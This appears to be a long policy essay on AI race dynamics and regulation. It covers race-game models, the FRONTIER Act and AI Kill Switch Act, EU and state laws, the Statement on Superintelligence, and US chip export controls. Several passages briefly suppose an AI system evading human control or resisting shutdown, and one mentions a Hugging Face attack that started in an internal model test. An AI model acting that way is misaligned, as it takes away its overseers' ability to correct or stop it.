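Older simulations suggest that the need for rules depends on how long the race lasts. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates developers who follow safety precautions, ignore them, or copy what their rival did last. Ignoring precautions makes a developer faster, for example one and a half times as fast, but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Over time, developers imitate whoever is doing best.

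In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything a developer earns on the way. If everyone is careless, they all reach the prize 1.5 times as fast, so the group benefits from carelessness as long as the risk of disaster is below about 33% (1 − 1/1.5).

But carelessness spreads even at much higher risks than that, because a careless developer beats a careful one. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against another careless one, a total of 1.5 prizes, which its extra speed raises to 2.25. A careful developer wins half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a careless one, a total of 0.5. Being careful does better only if the chance of avoiding disaster is below 0.5/2.25, or about 22%, which means a risk of disaster above 78%.

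Between 33% and 78%, every developer cuts corners, although all would be better off if none did. Han and colleagues argue that regulation is needed in this range. They think regulation below it would sacrifice useful progress, and above it developers are careful anyway. The range grows with more than two teams, because it becomes more likely that at least one is careless and wins.

In a long race, developers' earnings from their products along the way matter more than the distant prize. Careful developers usually do well without regulation, and strict monitoring can discourage risks worth taking. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers called short races "sprints" and long ones "marathons", and warned that one rule for all races would produce some bad outcomes.

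The race is probably short in the stage Gan describes, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for that stage range from 9 to 18 months. Opponents of rules could say that AI is a long race, and that may be true of many ordinary uses. This is a good reason to aim rules at the few companies building the most capable models.

The simulations also leave out harm to the public. In the basic version a disaster harms only the careless developer, and in the extended version it harms the other racers too. On these terms a 30% chance of disaster counts as acceptable in a sprint, but it would not if the disaster were a released virus.

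### Whether promises could be enough

In Gan's model, each company picks one speed and keeps it, so companies cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh let two companies change speed at any moment. In one outcome, evenly matched companies both pause while their AI models are only a little beyond what is safe, and race once they are far beyond it. Companies could therefore hold back without a law in theory, but this is harder to sustain when they can hide their progress. Disclosure rules can therefore help in a way that Gan's model leaves out, because a company that can see its rival holding back has less reason to speed up.

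Penalties for breaking safety commitments also help. A follow-up to the sprint simulations, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), proposes letting developers choose whether to make a safety pledge and punishing those who break it. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes the result as a "bottom-up, binding agreement." The White House Accord includes a pledge but no punishment for breaking it. If companies privately agreed to add a speed limit, they might also violate antitrust law, which is one advantage of having Congress set the limit.

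*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which participants could choose safe or unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game is very different from decision-making in a company, but if companies behave similarly, a rule that covers only the leader would miss the company most tempted to choose unsafe development.

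All of these models probably overstate how intense the race is. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most existing models assume the winner takes everything. Gan's model does not go quite that far, but its results are sensitive to how much a head start matters. If it mattered half as much, the three racing companies in his model would spend 8% on research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

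### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have required large developers to undergo outside audits twice a year, as IAPP's *A view from DC* explains, and barred states from regulating the field for three years.

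On July 23 the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It applies to anyone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its requirements increase with company size. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
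| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly outside audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also retain a licensed outside organization for continuous assessment |

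The yearly outside audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. The licensed outside organization has to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. It reports at least every six months, and it also reviews models that the company uses only internally.

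"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. To qualify, the model must have helped someone make a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evaded human control. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about how to weigh a small chance of such an incident against benefits such as faster drug research.

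Breaking these rules would cost up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Department could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the company could challenge either. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The administration had no such power in June 2026, when it used export control law against Anthropic's models.

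The bill sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so by Gan's analysis it would not slow the race. The emergency power might slow it indirectly, because a company that knows assessors are watching, and that a bad finding could shut down its research for weeks, has a reason not to go too fast. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes a stronger version, in which assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. The group guesses that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

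The quality of the assessors would matter a great deal. The company chooses and pays its auditor, as in financial auditing. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the results, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. The industry group NetChoice said the audits in the June draft could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act lets companies black out sensitive passages in what they publish and require auditors to read documents on the premises during the yearly audit.

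The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for every frontier developer, welcomed the plan as "the strongest federal proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The institute also asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and its text is likely to change. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human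 involvement, the stage at which Gan's takeoff begins. Any bill not passed before the new Congress starts in January must be reintroduced.

Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a competing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face in July began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so Lieu's bill might not have covered it. The FRONTIER Act probably would have, because it treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, which developers would have to report within 72 hours.

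### Laws already in force

Three states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, and it gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly outside audit. The FRONTIER Act borrows from all three, and as introduced it would stop states from adding new duties of these kinds.

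The European Union has gone furthest. Under its AI Act, makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The EU has postponed other parts of the law, but the European Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the maker to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

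For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum fine is $600 million. A single breach of the FRONTIER Act's reporting or audit duties that lasted a year would cost at most $365 million. Neither is trivial, but a company that thought a few months' head start was worth billions could decide to pay, so the power to take a model off the market is the stronger threat.

### Rivals abroad

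Binding rules would apply to Chinese companies that want American or European customers, so the most common objection, that an American law does not bind Chinese companies, is partly wrong. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce," and the EU's rules apply to anyone who sells a model in Europe. Carmakers already comply with foreign safety standards for the same reason.

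But enforcement would be difficult against a company with no offices or assets in the country. It would be nearly impossible for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. And market rules don't cover a model that the Chinese government keeps for itself.

The better reply is that rules have to fit within the lead. Gan's model contains no foreign rival, but his figures show roughly what a limit of that size could achieve. If all three American companies cut research from 50% to 25% of their computing power, the takeoff would last four months longer and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 66%. Cutting research to about 14% would make the takeoff eight months longer and lower the chance to roughly 57%. On these assumptions, a purely American speed limit that fits within a lead of four to eight months could reduce the risk by about 9 to 18 percentage points, far less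 than the 69 points from a delay of more than four years.

That is a gain for anyone who believes the scenario, but it uses up the whole lead, which people who want few rules would rather keep for other purposes.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Lawmakers have to set a threshold for which developers to regulate, and any threshold they choose will become outdated. If they choose 10²⁶ training operations, ordinary models will pass it as computing gets cheaper, and the rules will catch companies that pose little danger. Dangerous models will stay below it as developers learn to do more with less computing, including through distillation. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah state Rep. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" and opposes a long federal freeze on state laws partly because those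 laws might need to change quickly.

The usual reply is to let officials update the thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials must review the thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them. They must also take improvements in efficiency into account, even though those improvements are a reason to lower the thresholds. The EU's version is more flexible, because the Commission can change its threshold and can also single out a model below it that it considers just as risky as those above.

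A test is also harder to evade if it is based on the company as well as the model, because a developer that spends $1 billion on AI cannot easily hide the spending or engineer its way around the test. But a spending test misses a small company that copies a large one's results, and the FRONTIER Act covers no company, however much it spends, until it has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations.

Supporters of binding rules can argue that the largest developers are the first to build models with each new dangerous capability, so rules on them apply when the danger is least understood. That benefit lasts only until other developers catch up, and the makers of open-weight models have recently needed only a few months to do so.

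## The case for restriction: halting development at home, denying chips abroad

An audit helps only if the auditors can recognize a dangerous model and have it stopped in time. Some people doubt that anyone could do this with superintelligence, so they want governments to ban companies from building it. A second group, which overlaps little with the first, consists mostly of members of Congress and security officials worried about China. They accept American development but want to keep China from getting the best chips.

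### The call for a prohibition

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in." The institute's better-known open letter of 2023 had called for a pause of at least six months. In Asia Times, one signer of the new statement stressed that it calls for a global ban, not a temporary pause. The ban would still be a moratorium, since it would end once both conditions were met, but that could take decades.

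The signers disagree on many other issues. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Hinton, a pioneer of the field, alongside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The AI Track's *Leading AI, Business, and Media Figures Call for Superintelligence Ban* adds Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and several AI researchers based in China. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures by the end of the first day. The list shows that the worry crosses party lines, but signing commits nobody to supporting a particular law.

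Polling also gives some support for restriction. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), plex's forum post announcing the statement, cites a survey in which 64% of people thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. This is good evidence that few people like the present course, but weaker evidence that most want a ban. Some of the 64% might be satisfied with strict testing, and some might change their minds if they expected China to continue development.

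The main argument for a ban is that some errors cannot be undone. Companies can recall faulty cars and regulators can withdraw harmful drugs, but nobody could recall an AI system that had escaped human control and could resist being shut down. The signers list loss of control and human extinction among the risks, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

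Waiting also does irreversible harm. If superintelligence would cure a disease, more people will die of it the longer development is halted. The case for a halt therefore depends on how much safer each year of waiting makes the technology. A ten-year halt would be easy to defend if it cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 1%, but not if it cut it only to 9.9%.

### Going slowly while the harms are unknown

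In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast to adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, an economy's sectors can switch one by one to a new technology that is more productive than the old one but carries unknown risks. Society learns about those risks over time, but some sectors that have switched may be unable to switch back if the harm appears.

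The best plan is to adopt the technology in a few sectors first and speed up as the evidence improves. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

Suppose a bank can hand its payment system to an AI this year or wait until next year. Switching now earns it 10 units in the first year. There is a 10% chance that the AI has a hidden flaw that is discovered next year. By then, a bank that has switched cannot go back, and the flaw would lose it 80 units. The expected loss is 8, less than the 10 it earns, so switching now is worthwhile. If the AI instead becomes twice as powerful over the year and the damage doubles to 160, the expected loss is 16, and the bank should wait. Faster progress also makes the AI more useful from next year on, but a bank that waits gets that benefit too if the AI proves sound.

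Private companies will still move too fast if other people bear part of the damage. If the bank's customers would suffer three quarters of the loss, the bank counts an expected loss of only 4 units and switches this year.

A tax on the technology could correct this, but Acemoglu and Lensman find that treating all sectors alike is generally not enough. A tax high enough to protect the payment system would also discourage people from using AI to translate menus. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they tentatively recommend a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors.

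This argument supports using AI gradually. It supports a ban on development only in an extreme case, where the first use of a system could do irreversible damage. Testing such a system on a laboratory's own computers already counts as use. The model also includes no foreign rival, so it cannot show whether one country should go slowly while another does not.

Some economists doubt that restricting AI in advance is the right approach. Joshua Gans, of the University of Toronto, finds that regulating after the fact, particularly by making companies pay for the harm they cause, works better in many scenarios because people know more about the technology by then. But the threat of lawsuits does little to prevent a disaster whose damages no company could pay.

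### What a halt would have to define

A government cannot enforce a ban on "superintelligence" itself, because nobody can measure whether an unbuilt system would exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. The law would have to limit something that officials can measure earlier in development. Training computation is the easiest to measure, since large data centers are hard to hide, though officials would have to keep lowering the limit. They could instead forbid systems that pass certain tests, such as doing a researcher's job unaided, but those tests can only be run after training, when the system already exists.

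The law would also have to specify what stays legal. If companies are allowed to keep selling their current models, they keep large data centers running, and they can switch those chips from serving customers to training a new model. Inspectors would therefore need to check what the chips are doing, not just count them. Companies could also use their current models to look for better training methods, which takes far less computing power than a full training run and is harder to detect.

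Someone would then have to decide when to lift the ban. "Broad scientific consensus" might mean a vote by a national academy or agreement among nine in ten experts, and the signers do not say which. "Strong public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or an act of Congress.

A further problem is that the supply of chips could keep growing during a halt. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a company that stops for two years will have 16 times as much when it starts again. It could make up much of the lost progress in a short and dangerous burst. A halt could avoid this by also capping chip purchases, or by ending in stages with limits on the pace of development.

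### The rival that keeps building

Opponents most often object that a halt in the United States would not stop China. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. An American halt would give such companies time to catch up and then pull ahead.

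Supporters of a halt reply that they are asking for a worldwide ban, and that a system nobody can control would be as dangerous to Beijing as to Washington. The signatures from China suggest that some researchers there agree. But researchers do not decide Chinese policy, and the country's leaders would have to share their fear. Whether a halt is in a state's interest depends on how large it thinks the danger and the winner's advantage are. A joint halt would also need some way to check compliance.

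The other reply is to limit China's access to chips. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models on Nvidia's chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run finished models, according to Inc. Russia. If the United States can limit the supply of Nvidia's chips to China, it can slow its rival without a treaty and perhaps slow down itself without losing the race.

### How the chip controls work

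Since October 2022, the US government has tried to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power they need to develop and deploy frontier models, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This approach works because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and American companies, mainly Nvidia, design nearly all the best ones.

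The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates each chip by its "total processing performance," which is roughly the number of calculations it does per second times the number of bits in each calculation. Exporters need a license to send powerful chips to China. For most of these chips, the bureau applies a presumption of denial, meaning that it refuses unless there is a strong reason not to.

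In January 2026 the bureau made an exception for a middle group of chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of chips that score below 21,000 and move less than 6,500 gigabytes of data per second to and from memory. Nvidia's H200, released in 2023, qualifies. Nvidia's newer B300, from its Blackwell generation, moves about 8,000 gigabytes and does not. To get a license, the exporter has to meet several conditions:

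- **American customers come first.** The sale must not delay any order from the United States, and exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers.
- **An independent American laboratory tests the chips.** It confirms that they are no more powerful than the exporter says, using samples from each batch.
- **The buyer controls who uses them.** It must screen its customers and keep unauthorized ones from using the chips remotely.

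These limits also apply to Chinese companies abroad. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that they need a license to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located.

For years, though, a Chinese company could rent advanced chips that it could not buy. A data center operator in Malaysia with no Chinese owner would import the chips legally. A developer in China would then pay for time on them, send its data and instructions over the internet, and get back a trained model, without any chip entering China. An October 2023 rule forbade exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether renting counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

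### Two years of loosening and tightening

| When | Decision | China's access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that rule | Looser |
| December 2025 | The administration agrees to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
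| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts renting through foreign data centers | Tighter |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill | Tighter, if passed |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the H200 decision, according to Lau and colleagues. On November 19, 2026, Rep. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, released records of the licensing that followed. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), he said Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and won approval for more than 879,000.

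As of May 11, the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, three companies the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). None of the approved chips had shipped by then. Nvidia later made what it called limited shipments, which brought in less than 1% of its data center revenue in one quarter, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Nvidia stopped the shipments in November.

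The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, shows how hard the controls are to enforce. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. In October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang admitted to an affair with her and resigned, but returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them.

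A week earlier the department had issued its rule on renting chips. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 reach the limit. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days from November 19 to get a license. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent company. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

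The limit applies to a single data center or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese developer may still be able to rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centers. That would let it serve many customers, but training one large model requires chips that work closely together.

The rule could also fail in court. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill that would have given it authority over such rentals, but Congress never passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore finds it unclear whether the bureau has the authority to impose the whole rule. The bureau now maintains that some past rentals were already illegal, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

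Congress may soon settle part of this by law. On December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put three bills in the defense package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and limit remote access. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent one. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML. Beijing called such measures a threat to global supply chains when Congress first moved to include them in July (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

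As of December 4, leaders had not released the final text, and the defense package still had to pass. It has passed every year for half a century, so the three bills will probably become law.

### Whether the controls buy time

The controls have held back China's chip industry. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar figure even with generous assumptions about Huawei's output. It explains that export controls on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, on an older process. In September 2026 Huawei said it could not meet demand even in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

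China has removed some bottlenecks. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have enough factory capacity by the end of that year. The main constraint in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip quickly. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Most of Huawei's current output therefore depends on foreign stockpiles, smuggling and weaker substitutes. Chinese memory production should grow toward 2030, but Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years.

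A long lead in chips has given the United States a lead of only about four to eight months in models. Part of the reason is that Nvidia sells to the whole world, so its output overstates the advantage of American developers. Chinese developers have also used Nvidia chips that they bought or rented, and learned to train models more cheaply. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so any estimate of how many months the controls have added to the lead is a guess. The controls may add more if AI takes over AI research, since experiments need chips.

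Critics say the chip controls help Huawei. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia sold 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year before, while Huawei sold 572,000, according to Yeniçağ's *Çin pazarında yapay zekâ depremi*. These counts are rough, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company's share in China fell to zero. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, and that money will pay for research on better chips.

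But Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so extra demand cannot raise its output much until it gets more memory and better factories. For now, the controls on memory and chipmaking machines therefore matter more than the customers Nvidia loses.

Changing course may have served the United States worse than either policy would have alone. After Washington blocked sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in 2025, Chinese officials began pushing companies toward domestic chips, according to ServerNews. That push was already under way when Nvidia got permission to sell the more powerful H200. The United States had given China a reason to become independent of American chips, then offered to sell it better ones. The H200s approved by May outnumbered all the chips Huawei sold in China in the first half of 2026, and an H200 is faster than Huawei's newest chip of that period. If Nvidia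 had delivered them all, the licenses would have undone much of what the controls had achieved.

### Why it is easier to restrict a rival

A government that fears losing a race has a reason to oppose a halt at home, which gives up part of its lead, and to support export controls, which add to that lead or at least slow its decline. A politician can therefore support chip controls without deciding how dangerous AI is.

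A halt would also hurt more Americans than chip controls do. It would hurt the country's most valuable companies, their investors and everyone who uses their products. Chip controls hurt Chinese companies, whose owners and workers can't vote in American elections. In the United States, the controls mostly hurt a few chip sellers, and they may even help American AI developers by leaving more chips for them.

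The government also already has the legal power to restrict chip exports. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can change chip rules without first asking for public comment, as it did when it loosened them in January 2026 and again when it tightened them in November. No comparable law lets the government stop an American company from training a model, so doing that would take an act of Congress.

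Even so, restricting a rival is hard when an important domestic company depends on the sales. In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, got Congress to drop a measure that would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who sponsored it, told Huang at a hearing on December 3, 2026, that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the proper restrictions were already in place. The tougher bills advanced only after a scandal had weakened Nvidia in Washington. ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue from China, won a smaller concession. The Match Act would now let it service restricted machines there with American permission, instead of banning the work.

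## When racing is a state's best choice

The case against a halt depends on the claim that the United States does better by racing whatever China does, and vice versa. If so, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, each might stop out of self-interest once it trusted the other to stop too. Researchers have built several models to find out when the claim holds.

### Close rivals take the most risk

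Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, wins. A winner that chose a safety of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value a team places on a rival's success depends on the enmity between them. At zero enmity, the team values it as much as its own success, and at an enmity of 1, no more than a disaster.

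Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.9, the follower can win by choosing a little under 0.7. It will do so, because a nearly 70% chance of success is better than losing, which has no value to it. The leader therefore has to lower its safety until the follower gains nothing by overtaking. That happens at 0.2, where the follower could win only by taking no precautions, and the leader wins with an 80% chance of disaster.

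In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 would cut the risk to 40%. With a lead of 0.2, halving that enmity would cut the risk to 60%.

Knowing more about each other can also make things worse. The figures below use Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with enmity set to 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

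| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A small cut in safety can win the race outright for a team that knows it is just behind, but it only slightly improves the chances of a team that has no idea where it stands.

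The United States and China are close in AI and fairly well informed about each other because of public tests and open-weight models. Governments still have reason to measure AI progress. Each team in this model chooses its safety level only once, but rivals who can react to each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hold back more easily when progress is visible.

The model also assumes that a disaster is no worse than losing the race, even between the bitterest enemies, so no team can fear the AI more than it fears its rival. This assumption favors racing, and a more recent model does not make it.

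### A race between two states

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) respond to critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that had argued a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China." Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, so they had a side in the dispute, but anyone can check the paper's mathematics.

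In the model, two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. The better choice depends on the capability gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and the uncertainty about who will win. A state that races takes a 15% risk of catastrophe, which would harm both states equally.

A simplified version with two equally capable states shows the main result. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, it finishes first, with an 85% chance of winning and a 15% chance of catastrophe. If both race, each has a 42.5% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is still 15%.

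| | This state's payoff | If C is 1 | If C is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only this state races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Only the rival races | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.175 |

When C is 1, a state does better by racing whether or not its rival pauses. This is the prisoner's dilemma that opponents of a halt describe. When C is 4, a state whose rival pauses earns 0.25 by racing and 0.5 by pausing too. The two payoffs are equal when 0.85 − 0.15C = 0.5, at a C of about 2.3. Above that, a joint pause is stable as long as each state trusts the other to keep it.

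A huge shared danger gives a state a reason not to start a race, but if its rival is already racing, racing is better no matter how large C is. The gain from racing is always 0.425, because the rival's AI might destroy both states whether or not this one builds its own.

A C of 2.3 means that the drop from defeat to catastrophe is 2.3 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. A leader who thinks Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction has a C of 0 and will race. A leader who thinks the country could recover from domination but not from extinction may have a C of 10 or 100.

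The result also depends heavily on the 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues chose it as a middle figure between median forecasts of human extinction, which are often around 5%, and an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. In the simplified version, a 5% risk would raise the turning point from 2.3 to 9, and a 30% risk would lower it to about 0.7.

### What the full model adds

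In the full model, a state that races does not always win. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability, so a racing state draws level with a pausing one that was 0.15 ahead. The uncertainty, σ, determines how often the weaker state wins. The appendix gives four thresholds for C, two for each state, which reduce to two formulas. In these, W is the winner's advantage, r is the 15% risk, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and q is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

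A state keeps a pause that its rival also keeps when

C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

It pauses even though its rival is racing when

C ≥ (W(1 − r) / r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1

For equal states with a σ of 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1, the threshold is about 1.6 for keeping a joint pause and about 8.9 for pausing alone. As σ shrinks to zero, which gives the simplified version, the first threshold rises to 2.3 and the second becomes infinite.

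The important difference is the second threshold, which arises because a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18% of the time, and its AI is safe if it wins. When C is large enough, that chance of a safe outcome is worth more than the better odds of winning from racing.

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds":

- In Preemption, both states race, because each fears a rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
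- In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the result depends on what each state expects of the other.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.

Which world the states are in depends on C and the gap between them. The ranges below come from the formulas, again with σ = 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1.

| Capability gap | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
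|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

A wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause, even alone, and the follower less willing. This complicates the hope that chip controls would let the United States slow down safely, because a wider American lead would also make China less interested in a joint pause unless it greatly feared a catastrophe. Nobody knows what size of gap, such as 0.1 or 0.2, corresponds to a real lead of four to eight months.

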